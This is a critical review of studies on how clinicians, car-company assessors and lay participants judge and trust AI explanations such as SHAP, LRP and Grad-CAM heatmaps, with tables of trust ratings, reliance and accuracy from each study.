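Clinicians approve of an explanation most readily when its top features are the ones they would have chosen. In the German study, SHAP gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. One cardiologist said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 critical care clinicians in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and 12 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking.

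This is a judgement of plausibility, and the German study's design made any other judgement unlikely. Before the interviews, two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, checked the case and its explanations for clinical plausibility. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant no participant saw a SHAP chart that contradicted medical knowledge. The interviews therefore cannot show whether clinicians would notice such a chart, or what they would do about it.

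Comparing a chart with one's own reasoning is still useful, because a medically irrelevant top feature gives the clinician a good reason to look again. A relevant top feature is much weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because a model can pick the right feature and give it too much weight. NT-proBNP also rises in kidney disease, for example, so a model could rank it first, as a cardiologist would, and still overestimate the risk of heart failure. Four of the Australian clinicians said that a plausible explanation might reinforce or challenge their view, and a senior doctor among them would reconsider if the explanation made sense, which could correct a mistake or cause one.

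The German participants found more to object to in counterfactuals, because each one describes a specific altered patient. One cardiologist rejected a suggested sodium level as incompatible with life. The same cardiologist worried that a colleague might see that higher haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk and order a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. An internist pointed out that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP.

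Participants were less critical of SHAP in this respect, though the same mistake is possible. Four thought the chart could help them choose a treatment, and one cardiologist planned to consider it when deciding on doses. Looking for anaemia because haemoglobin has a long bar is harmless and may be useful. Changing a dose for that reason assumes that SHAP scores measure causes, which they do not.

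### Units, normal ranges and missing context

Several German participants could not interpret the axis labels and units of the SHAP chart at first. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," said a cardiologist with 25 years' experience. The confusion is understandable because clinicians are used to seeing potassium or haemoglobin in units of concentration, whereas the length of a SHAP bar measures how far that value moved the prediction. A normal blood value can therefore have a longer bar than an alarming one.

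A brief explanation from the interviewer cleared this up, and Haas and colleagues concluded that clinicians need practical guidance more than technical training. This is probably right, but the interviewers asked participants for their impressions and did not test whether they read the chart correctly. People do not always notice when they misread a chart or table. Six participants, for example, thought the rows of the counterfactual table were measurements of one patient over time, when each row was a separate hypothetical case.

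Experts most often asked for information that attribution scores don't contain. A heart failure nurse said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. Cardiologists wanted to see how values had changed, since a steep rise can matter more than a single high reading. One said a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

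Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians also asked for trends and other information they could act on. A senior nurse saw little use in learning that a long hospital stay had raised the predicted risk, because staff already know that long stays lead to complications. Nine of the clinicians wanted more information about the patient's history and other illnesses. In the Netherlands, about half of the interviewees asked, unprompted, which data the developers had used to train the model and how they had tested it. Some also wanted to know how certain each prediction was.

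Designers can put normal ranges, trends and test results on the same screen as a SHAP chart. Clinicians need this information, but if they then made better decisions, the improvement might come mostly from the additions rather than the chart. Patient history is harder to add. If the model never received it, the scores cannot reflect it, and the clinician has to judge whether the history should overrule the prediction. The infectious disease specialist in Pavia complained about having to judge cases without meeting the patients.

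### Heatmaps are easy to see and hard to interpret

Pathologists also clearly preferred visual explanations in *The Explainability Paradox*, a study by Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022). The study used a survey and qualitative methods to examine how they responded to samples of explanation techniques for digital pathology, the analysis of scanned tissue on a computer. Evans and colleagues nevertheless concluded that developers of explanations for medicine face difficult dilemmas, and they proposed design principles to make such explanations safer and more effective.

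A heatmap's simplicity is a bigger drawback for some jobs than for others. For *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) interviewed two executives, three developers and four technicians at a Brazilian telemedicine company. The company was developing a model to flag unreadable heart recordings before patients left the clinic, since many live far away. Participants saw a heatmap with the most important part of the recording in red, a counterfactual with the faulty part replaced, and a fact sheet about the model.

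All nine found the heatmap useful, and almost all thought it was the best choice for technicians. One said, "The less information, the better." This makes sense because a technician mainly needs to find the faulty part of the recording and then repeat the test. But the heatmap only helps with recordings that the model flags, and in a test set where half the recordings were unreadable, the model flagged only 44% of the unreadable ones. The staff worried about colleagues who refused to use AI and about doctors who left their work to it.

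In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons gave heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations they rated. One surgeon complained that a heatmap shows where the AI is looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another noticed that the colours were concentrated on the most obvious anatomical boundaries and less on the neighbouring areas, where a cut is most dangerous. This is a strong reason to reject a heatmap, because surgeons most need help in those areas.

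Haas and colleagues summarise a 2024 survey in which 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, compared Grad-CAM with LIME on chest X-rays. The clinicians rated the two methods about equally for clinical relevance and comprehensibility but generally preferred Grad-CAM, which seemed more coherent and accurate and had richer visual detail. Some of that coherence may have come from the software, which smooths Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

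### When explanations disagree

Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from adult, children's and newborn intensive care in Australia about this problem. They showed them a prototype that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs set off the hospital's early warning system. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction according to each of two methods. It labelled the methods only "Method 1" and "Method 2", so the findings concern ranked factors in general and not SHAP in particular.

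For one patient, Method 1 put the vital sign that set off the alarm at the top of its list, while Method 2 did not list it at all. For the other, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct for both patients.

The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much. Six said that accurate predictions mattered more to them than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take any alert seriously and examine the patient "even if the explanation's not that great". A senior doctor compared the two lists to different pieces of evidence that lead to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 14 treated an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and weighed it with everything else they knew. If a nurse examines the patient regardless of the explanation, the explanation can do only limited harm or good.

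Three participants, however, warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and the same senior doctor said that information out of context could make a clinician less certain. A junior doctor expected teams to use the tools as "bargaining chips" in arguments, because people trust data on a screen more than a colleague's intuition. In such arguments, the hospital's choice of method could matter a great deal.

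Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians may tolerate some disagreement as long as the prediction is accurate and the explanations remain clinically meaningful. This condition is hard to apply because nobody knows whether an alert is accurate when it appears. The scenarios did not include the harder case of a false alert that one of the two explanations makes look convincing. Rahman and colleagues call for research on plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

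Treating the vital sign that set off the alarm as the right explanation is also a problem, because it shows what happened to the patient, while an attribution method is supposed to show what influenced the model. If the model predicted the deterioration mainly from the length of the patient's stay, a method that reported this would be faithful but would fail the comparison with the alarm. A neonatal doctor said that one method made more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". Clinicians who choose between explanations this way may choose the less faithful one.

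### Goodwill decisions at a car maker

A study at BMW, by a different team from the one that interviewed the cardiologists, makes a stronger claim about trust. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines "goodwill" payments, which the company makes towards repairs that the warranty does not cover. A model trained on human assessors' past decisions recommends how much of the cost to pay, from 0% to 100%. The researchers used two online surveys, which they refined with staff in focus groups.

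The first survey had 36 respondents: 16 assessors, 12 IT specialists and eight people in supervisory roles, such as business specialists. They read descriptions of several kinds of explanation and rated all of them useful, especially feature importance for individual cases. The researchers acknowledged that many respondents may not have understood the differences between the kinds. They then used SHAP to produce two graphical and two written explanations for the second survey, which 23 staff answered.

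These staff preferred text to charts, unlike the clinicians. The most popular version listed the factors for and against a payment and compared the model's recommendation with what the car dealer had requested. It left out the size of each factor's contribution, which is SHAP's main output. The researchers suggest that people without a technical background find text more natural. Presentation may therefore matter as much as the method, and people who prefer "SHAP" in one workplace may be choosing bar charts, a preference that people in another workplace may not share.

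The claim about trust is based on responses to a single statement, "The explanation increased my trust in the decision support system", to which the median answer was "agree". Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues tested whether assessors, IT specialists and supervisory staff answered differently, found no significant difference, and concluded that all three groups agreed that their trust had increased. But a test on groups of 11, six and six people can easily miss a real difference, and it doesn't measure whether trust had risen. Nobody measured trust before the staff saw the explanations. Staff had helped to shape the system, which the researchers believe also improved attitudes towards it. BMW funded the work and employed two of its authors.

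The median respondent also agreed that they would follow the model's suggestion because of the explanation. It is hard to say whether they should, because a goodwill payment has no correct answer to compare it with. Technical tests give some reason for caution. When the researchers slightly changed details such as a car's mileage or the cost of parts, the two most important features hardly ever changed, but the top five changed in about half of the test cases. Two customers with almost identical requests could therefore get noticeably different lists of reasons, and an assessor who looks at one request at a time would not see this.

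### Trust from accuracy and long use

Experts often talk about an AI's record when interviewers ask what would make them trust it. Eleven of the 14 Australian clinicians mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or seeing predictions come true. Five of the 15 German participants said trust takes a long time and depends on continuous use, and that a good explanation can help this process but not replace it. Three of the eight Dutch interviewees who discussed trust said it comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved. They already trust laboratory results without knowing exactly how the equipment works.

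A doctor can trust a blood test because other people have checked it against known samples. A feature-importance chart cannot replace that kind of check, which is a good argument against relying on explanations alone. One Dutch interviewee added that even a doctor who trusts the system must still answer for a decision that was "not your own thought".

Rahman and colleagues infer that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as users gain experience with it. The idea is plausible, but it is based on participants' expectations. None of the 14 participants reported using AI-driven decision support at work, and three still charted patients' observations on paper.

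General statements about understanding and trust can hide such differences, as a survey at an American hospital group shows. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, found that 45 of 57 emergency and critical care staff agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, but only 27 agreed that AI provides reliable insights. While 43 would trust AI for a stable patient, only 25 would for a critically ill one. The survey asked about AI in general and did not test SHAP or heatmaps, so it records what staff believe about explanations rather than how they respond to them.

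Clinicians can also be less cautious than they say they are. In Pavia, Bergomi and colleagues chose the ten cases so that the model was right about the first five and wrong about the last five. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which. Together they accepted 86 of 100 predictions, so even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

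This does not prove that SHAP misled the clinicians. They gave a single verdict after seeing all three explanations, and nobody judged the cases without explanations. A "wrong" prediction was one that differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the think-aloud sessions suggested that many of these cases were borderline. The emergency doctor spent longer studying the patients' details in these cases, but still agreed with nine of the ten predictions overall. Two of the ten clinicians had described themselves as sceptical of AI before the study, but each accepted at least four of the five wrong predictions.

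## Do explanations raise the trust that users report?

In 2025, Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found that users tend to trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. The correlation was 0.196, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. In experiments that gave clinicians SHAP charts, the results ranged from a clear rise in reported trust to no detectable change. Some of that variation is probably due to differences in what the researchers compared the charts with and how they asked about trust.

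### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. The square of 0.196 is 0.038, so variation in explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Other factors, such as the system's accuracy and the user's temperament, account for the rest.

This correlation is larger than it may sound. If it came from an experiment in which half the participants got explanations, that half would report trust about 0.4 standard deviations higher, on average, than the other half. A randomly chosen participant who got explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen participant who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

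However, a correlation between explainability and trust doesn't show that adding an explanation, such as a SHAP chart, would raise trust. The correlation can also come from a survey in which people rate how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the system may rate it highly on both, and someone who already trusts it may feel that they understand it.

Results also varied between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimated that 78% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability would then hardly matter for trust in some settings and matter quite a lot in others, so the average is a poor guide for any particular hospital or bank.

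Atf and Lewis call their result "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results section. "Weak" is closer to the usual rule of thumb, in which a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. They also describe 30 of the 90 studies as qualitative, although their rules excluded qualitative studies. This matters because interviews don't normally produce a correlation to pool. The figure is best read as a rough estimate for explanations in general, not for SHAP, LRP or Grad-CAM in particular.

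### SHAP charts for ordering blood

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine, tested more directly what a SHAP chart adds. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They read short patient cases, made a decision, saw an AI system's advice and then decided again. Sometimes they saw only the AI's result, sometimes the result with a SHAP explanation, and sometimes both plus a written clinical interpretation. There were six cases for each version.

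| Average across 63 clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The clinicians rated their trust using the questionnaire that Hoffman and colleagues recommended for explainable AI, which has eight statements with five possible answers each. The average answer rose from 3.2, close to neutral, to 3.6 with SHAP and 3.9 with both SHAP and the written interpretation. The researchers balanced the order of the three versions across participants, so practice or tiredness should not have favoured any of them. But every clinician saw all three, so many could probably guess which one the researchers hoped would do best.

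Adding the written interpretation raised the weight of advice about as much as adding the SHAP chart had. No group saw the interpretation without the chart, so the experiment cannot show whether a few sentences in clinical language would have worked as well alone.

Some of the improvement in the other ratings is less impressive than it looks. Clinicians who saw only a result were bound to report low satisfaction with the explanation, because they had none. Participants also agreed less that the system had "too much inconsistency" when they saw explanations, although an explanation doesn't change the system's advice. Their average agreement fell from 2.5 out of 5 to 2.0 with SHAP and 1.8 with the interpretation.

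The weight of advice doesn't depend on the correct answer, so these figures don't show whether the clinicians ordered blood more accurately. If the AI advised too few units for a patient, following it more closely would have made the shortage worse.

Clinicians in surgical departments also reported more trust without a significant change in reliance. Their trust scores rose from 25.1 to 29.0 with SHAP and 30.9 with the interpretation, much like everyone else's, but their weight of advice was 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58. In emergency departments, weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then 0.83. These groups were small, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a hospital that looked only at the questionnaires would have expected much larger changes in the surgical staff's decisions.

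### SHAP charts for admitting cancer patients

An earlier test of SHAP found no such rise in trust. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals, 18 of them doctors, whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and Covid-19. A tool called CORONET gave each patient a score from 0 to 3 on a coloured bar and recommended admission for scores above 1. For the first five patients, participants saw only the score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a scatter plot that compared the patient with earlier ones, including some for whom the model had been wrong.

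Beforehand, 20 of the 23 said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation. But when they got this information, their ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. The averages hid movement in both directions:

| Participants, out of 23 | Gave a higher rating with explanations | Gave a lower rating with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 8 | 5 |
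| Help in making safe decisions | 6 | 6 |
| Reassurance | 5 | 8 |
| Help when unsure what to do | 12 | 5 |

A drop in reassurance is not necessarily a failure, because CORONET considers only how severe the Covid-19 is and can miss emergencies caused by the cancer or its treatment. A doctor who noticed this from the SHAP chart would have been right to trust it less. But few participants seem to have noticed this. Thirteen said the explanations made no difference to their understanding of when and why the model was wrong, and four said they understood this less well than before.

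The result is weak evidence that SHAP has no effect on trust. With 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The cases with explanations always came last, so participants may have been more practised, or more bored, by the time they saw a SHAP chart. They also worked online without supervision, and nine of them spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, which left little time to study the charts.

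The fixed order also makes the decision times hard to interpret. Participants who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds per case with explanations and 48 seconds without. Wysocki and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, meaning that the explanation reassured people who already agreed and so discouraged further thought. This is plausible, but practice could also explain the shorter times.

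The researchers were too confident in claiming "strong evidence" that explanations helped with ambiguous cases, because the rise in that rating narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). It is still the most promising result in the table, since doctors who are unsure have the most to gain from a good second opinion, although they would also have trouble recognizing a bad one.

### Asking clinicians whether their trust rose

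Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared Integrated Gradients with counterfactuals and if-then rules in a study of 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients is an attribution method. It scores each input by how much it moves the prediction away from the prediction for a baseline patient.

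Participants looked at five patients whom a model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They saw all three explanations for each patient, in random order. They then rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Average agreement that the explanation increased trust | During the cases | After all five cases |
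|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rules | 0.30 | 0.41 |

All of these averages are significantly above zero, and Brown and colleagues concluded that explanations increase clinicians' trust. But nobody rated the predictions without an explanation, so participants had to judge whether their trust had changed, as in the BMW survey. The question was also leading, and participants whose trust had fallen could only disagree, as could those whose trust had stayed the same. At the start, the researchers asked how much participants trusted such models in general, and the average was 0.51. Asking this again at the end would have measured change better.

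The comparison between the explanations is more convincing, because every participant rated all three. Participants rated Integrated Gradients slightly but significantly higher than the other two during the cases, but the difference was no longer significant afterwards. In the free-text comments, 15 of 24 on the attribution charts were purely positive, compared with 4 of 23 on the counterfactuals. The German cardiologists also preferred SHAP, so clinicians seem to like attribution charts.

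Brown and colleagues also asked participants to list the five features that they thought best showed the patient was at risk, and let them revise the list after each explanation. Participants changed the rank of 0.81 features on average after an attribution chart, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. These changes show that some clinicians took notice of the explanations. The researchers also take them as a sign that explanations can improve decisions, but a revised list can be worse than the original. An experienced clinician had checked that all five patients would seem to be at high risk, so the study did not test whether an explanation would raise trust in a false alarm.

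### Why studies of clinicians disagree

For their review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust.

| Reported effect on trust | Studies | Number of clinicians in each |
|---|---|---|
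| Increase | 5 | 10, 31, 86, 295 and one not stated |
| No effect found | 3 | 2, 13 and 223 |
| Increase or decrease, depending on the explanation | 2 | 24 and 41 |

Counting studies this way makes the evidence that explanations increase trust look stronger than it is. The largest positive study (Liu et al., 2022) surveyed 295 Taiwanese physicians and found that those who saw an AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. This is a correlation between opinions, with the problems described above. The only study the review identifies as using SHAP (Martínez-Agüero et al., 2022) did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. In the pathology study (Evans et al., 2022), about 70% of respondents agreed that heatmaps and similar visual explanations had increased their trust, but they were again reporting a change that nobody had measured.

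The studies that found no effect are not much better. One had two participants and reached no clear conclusion. Another, from 2020, used 13 radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust. A 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues was stronger. They showed 223 physicians chest X-rays with and without marks highlighting the relevant area, and the marks had little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

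The studies probably disagree partly because they gave people different amounts of information without an explanation. The blood-ordering experiment showed only the result. The CORONET study showed a score on a coloured bar with the cut-off for admission marked, so doctors could already see whether a patient was a clear or borderline case. Between 57% and 74% of its participants gave positive answers about satisfaction, safety and similar matters before they saw any explanation, which left less room for SHAP to improve their answers.

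Expertise also matters. Participants in the CORONET study who knew less about such patients found the tool more helpful even without explanations. This suggests that novices trust AI more, but not that explanations affect them more. In the blood-ordering experiment, the most senior doctors gave the result a weight of 0.34 when it came without an explanation, compared with 0.51 among residents, who are still in training. With SHAP and the written interpretation, both groups gave it 0.73. The explanations therefore had a larger effect on the senior doctors, perhaps because they were more reluctant to act on a number without reasons.

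The content and format of an explanation can matter as much as whether one is given. In a 2023 study by Naiseh and colleagues (described by Rosenbacke and colleagues), 41 physicians and pharmacists found similar past cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than other kinds of explanation, and they skipped long or repetitive ones. They were also more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but no better at spotting when the recommendations were incorrect. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method and found that the format, text or chart, often mattered more than the method used to produce the scores.

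*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) reviews 20 papers on explainability from medicine and other fields. Several found that explanations raised trust, particularly heatmaps in complex visual tasks. Others found that showing users multiple explanations at once increased their mental effort or slowed them down, and in some cases trust did not rise.

The choice of questionnaire can also affect the result. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, visual explanations and ordinary language as explanations of an AI method that suggests which settings to try next. Total trust scores rose significantly with all three. However, the rise was significant in five of the questionnaire's six parts for rules, three for visual explanations and only one for ordinary language, so a study that used just one part could have found an effect or missed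 it. For rules, the total rose from 56.4 to 59.9, which is less than 0.2 points per statement on a five-point scale. Scores also rose for "propensity to trust", which is meant to measure how trusting a person is in general. An explanation of one system should not change that, so some of the increase may have been general goodwill.

Researchers also sometimes mix confidence with trust. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed studies of medical imaging up to November 2025. Of 33 assessments of trust or confidence, 24 found an increase, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. These results are more favourable than those of the 2024 review, but a doctor can become more confident in a diagnosis without trusting the AI more.

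In 2025, Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations used heatmaps to compare parts of each image with parts of training images, a different technique from SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM. After the clinicians saw these explanations, their average confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, a tiny but statistically significant change. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change was statistically significant in such a small group, but both were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

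## Which of the three methods makes users more trusting or more sceptical?

In an experiment Labarta and colleagues published in 2024, people mostly believed an image classifier when they saw a Grad-CAM or LRP heatmap and mostly doubted it when they saw a SHAP heatmap. None of the three methods helped them much to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Other studies suggest that users' trust also depends on the task and on how the explanation is displayed.

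### Judging a prediction without seeing it

Labarta and colleagues collected data in 2022 from 139 people, many recruited through a Berlin university's social media pages. Each participant looked at 24 photographs, each shown with its correct label and one explanation of a classifier's prediction, but not the prediction itself. Participants had to say whether the classifier had been right. It had been right for half the photographs, so random guessing would score 50%.

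Each participant saw six kinds of explanation, four times each. Five were heatmaps in the same colours, made with SHAP, LRP, Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The sixth was a set of confidence scores showing how strongly the classifier favoured its top three answers.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of right predictions that participants judged right, and specificity is the share of wrong predictions that they judged wrong. The paper misprints the formulas for both, but its results fit these standard definitions. Accuracy is the average of the two, as it should be with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

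| | SHAP | LRP | Grad-CAM | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Sensitivity | 33.5% | 74.8% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Specificity | 78.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% | 64.4% |
| Answered "the model was right" (calculated) | 28% | 67% | 68% | 55% |
| Discrimination, d′ (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

The last two rows are not in the paper. They are calculations from its published averages. The share of "right" answers is the average of the sensitivity and the share of wrong predictions that participants took to be right. The second measure, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from research on perception and separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes:

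$$d'=z(\text{sensitivity})-z(1-\text{specificity})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones has a d′ of 0, however often they say yes. The values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the averages of 139 people as if those averages came from one person.

The three heatmaps differed far more in how often participants judged the AI to be right (28% to 68%) than in how accurate those judgements were (55.8% to 60.3%). Participants were significantly more accurate with confidence scores than with any other explanation, and showed almost no bias towards either answer. With LIME and Integrated Gradients, they also judged the AI to be right about half the time (55% and 53%), so heatmaps do not always bias people towards one answer.

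Labarta and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM, LRP and confidence scores helped users most to trust an AI's decisions, and that SHAP helped them most, by far, to question one. The second conclusion overstates SHAP's benefit. With SHAP, participants caught 78% of the wrong predictions but also rejected 66% of the right ones. When they said the model was wrong, they were correct only 54% of the time. Participants using Grad-CAM said the model was wrong much less often, but they were correct 66% of the time when they did, so their doubts were more reliable.

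Leaning towards believing a model causes few mistakes when the model is usually right. If a classifier were right in 80 of 100 cases and people responded to the heatmaps as they did in the experiment, they would judge about 71 cases correctly with Grad-CAM, 68 with LRP and 42 with SHAP. Someone who ignored the heatmaps and always answered "right" would judge 80 correctly. Real users would probably answer "right" more often once they knew that the model was good, and so make fewer mistakes than these figures suggest. Still, Grad-CAM's advantage over SHAP here comes mostly from its users being more willing to believe the model.

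### Why the heatmaps may have had this effect

The experiment did not test why SHAP heatmaps caused so much doubt. One likely explanation is that participants judged the heatmaps on plausibility, by checking whether the colours covered the object named in the label. Grad-CAM draws a smooth patch that often sits on the object, even when the network has misidentified a dog's breed. A more scattered heatmap makes the classifier seem unreliable, whether or not the prediction is right.

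Participants also knew the truth but not the model's prediction, which is the reverse of a radiologist's position when using AI. The researchers had to hide one or the other, since anyone who saw both could simply compare them, and they acknowledged that the scenario was staged. The study therefore measured participants' willingness to believe that the model was right. It did not measure reported trust, or reliance, since participants had no advice to follow.

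Sensible answers could also count as mistakes. The researchers describe a classifier that correctly recognised a horse because of a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. A participant who saw the tag highlighted would have good reason to doubt the classifier, but that doubt would be scored as an error. The researchers could not rule out such cases because nobody knew which irrelevant clues the study's two networks had learned.

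A more serious gap is that nobody judged the photographs without an explanation. A clear picture of a common object is easier to classify than a cluttered one, so people might score above 50% from the photograph alone. The figures can be used to compare methods, but they do not show that any heatmap helped. *CX-ToM* (2021) reports an experiment that included people who got no explanations. People who saw heatmaps from attribution methods scored no better than that group on its measures of justified trust.

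The comparison between methods also needs caution. Twelve of the 24 photographs were the same for everybody. If each of these was always shown with the same kind of explanation, then half the answers about SHAP came from two pictures, and two unusually messy heatmaps could have made SHAP look worse than it is. Repeating the study with more pictures would test this.

### Spotting a classifier that uses an irrelevant clue

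Another test of all three methods asked people to look for a specific fault. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trained two image classifiers on photographs with a thick black border. The border was a useful shortcut for the first classifier because it appeared only in certain classes, but it carried no information for the second, where it appeared in every class. Cropping out the border lowered the first classifier's score for the class by 31% on average and hardly changed the second's.

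In September 2022 the researchers showed explanations to 125 online workers, 25 for each method. Each worker saw 14 pictures, half from each classifier, and said whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would again score 50%. The workers also rated how confident they were in their answers and how clear the explanations were.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
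| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Concept relevance propagation | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Ranking the four ordinary heatmaps by workers' accuracy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by workers' confidence. Workers with Integrated Gradients did no better than guessing but were the most confident, and workers with Grad-CAM were the most accurate but the least confident. Confidence barely differed between SHAP and LRP, so the exact order means little, but confidence clearly didn't indicate who was right. Clarity ratings didn't either, since workers rated LRP the clearest and it came second to last in accuracy.

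Grad-CAM's lead of seven points over LRP and five over SHAP may also be due to chance. With only 25 people per group, the published standard errors are too large to rule out the possibility that there was no difference. Part of SHAP's difficulty came from how the researchers applied it. They scored the picture in about 100 patches, and because the border ran through many of them, changing a few left most of the border in place.

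Concept relevance propagation, which the researchers were introducing, did much better than the other methods. It extends LRP by drawing a separate heatmap for each pattern the network has learned, with example pictures and a short label for each. The researchers edited some of the labels themselves, so part of the advantage may come from the wording. The result still supports the idea that people need to know what a network has found in an image as well as where.

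Grad-CAM did not make the workers trusting. With it, they said that the border had affected the prediction in about 61% of cases (again calculated from the published rates), including 47% of the cases in which it hadn't. Answering yes here meant suspecting the model, whereas in Labarta and colleagues' study it meant believing the model, and people with Grad-CAM leaned towards yes in both studies. The workers knew which fault to look for, which probably made them suspicious, and with every method they were better at detecting the border's influence than at ruling it out. A hospital therefore could not count on Grad-CAM to make its doctors more trusting, or on SHAP to make them more careful.

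### Ratings of trust in different heatmaps

People who see different heatmaps do not necessarily report different levels of trust. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, who each saw heatmaps from only one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation (which mostly highlights edges). The study did not include SHAP or LRP.

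For each of 12 classes, such as "ostrich", participants looked at three photographs with their heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
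| Average error when estimating the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about further photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Neither kind of trust differed significantly between the groups, and any real difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.4 points. Participants with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, though only by two or three points. They also made significantly fewer wrong judgements about the further photographs than the LIME group. Choosing between these methods by asking users about trust would therefore have missed Grad-CAM's small advantage.

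Technical tests would not have identified it either. Kares and colleagues scored the heatmaps on seven mathematical measures, including several of faithfulness, and Guided Backpropagation came out best on four of them. Before collecting data, they had also predicted that users would prefer Guided Backpropagation and do best with it. As in Labarta and colleagues' experiment, no group worked without heatmaps, so the study shows that the three methods had similar effects on trust, but not whether they raised or lowered it.

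An earlier and much smaller test seems to contradict this. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, showed ten people pairs of heatmaps for pictures of LEGO bricks and asked which one made them trust the system more. They chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time. But they had to choose one of the two, so a tiny preference counted as much as a strong one. Seeing two heatmaps side by side can also make it easy to prefer one, whereas most users at work will see only one kind.

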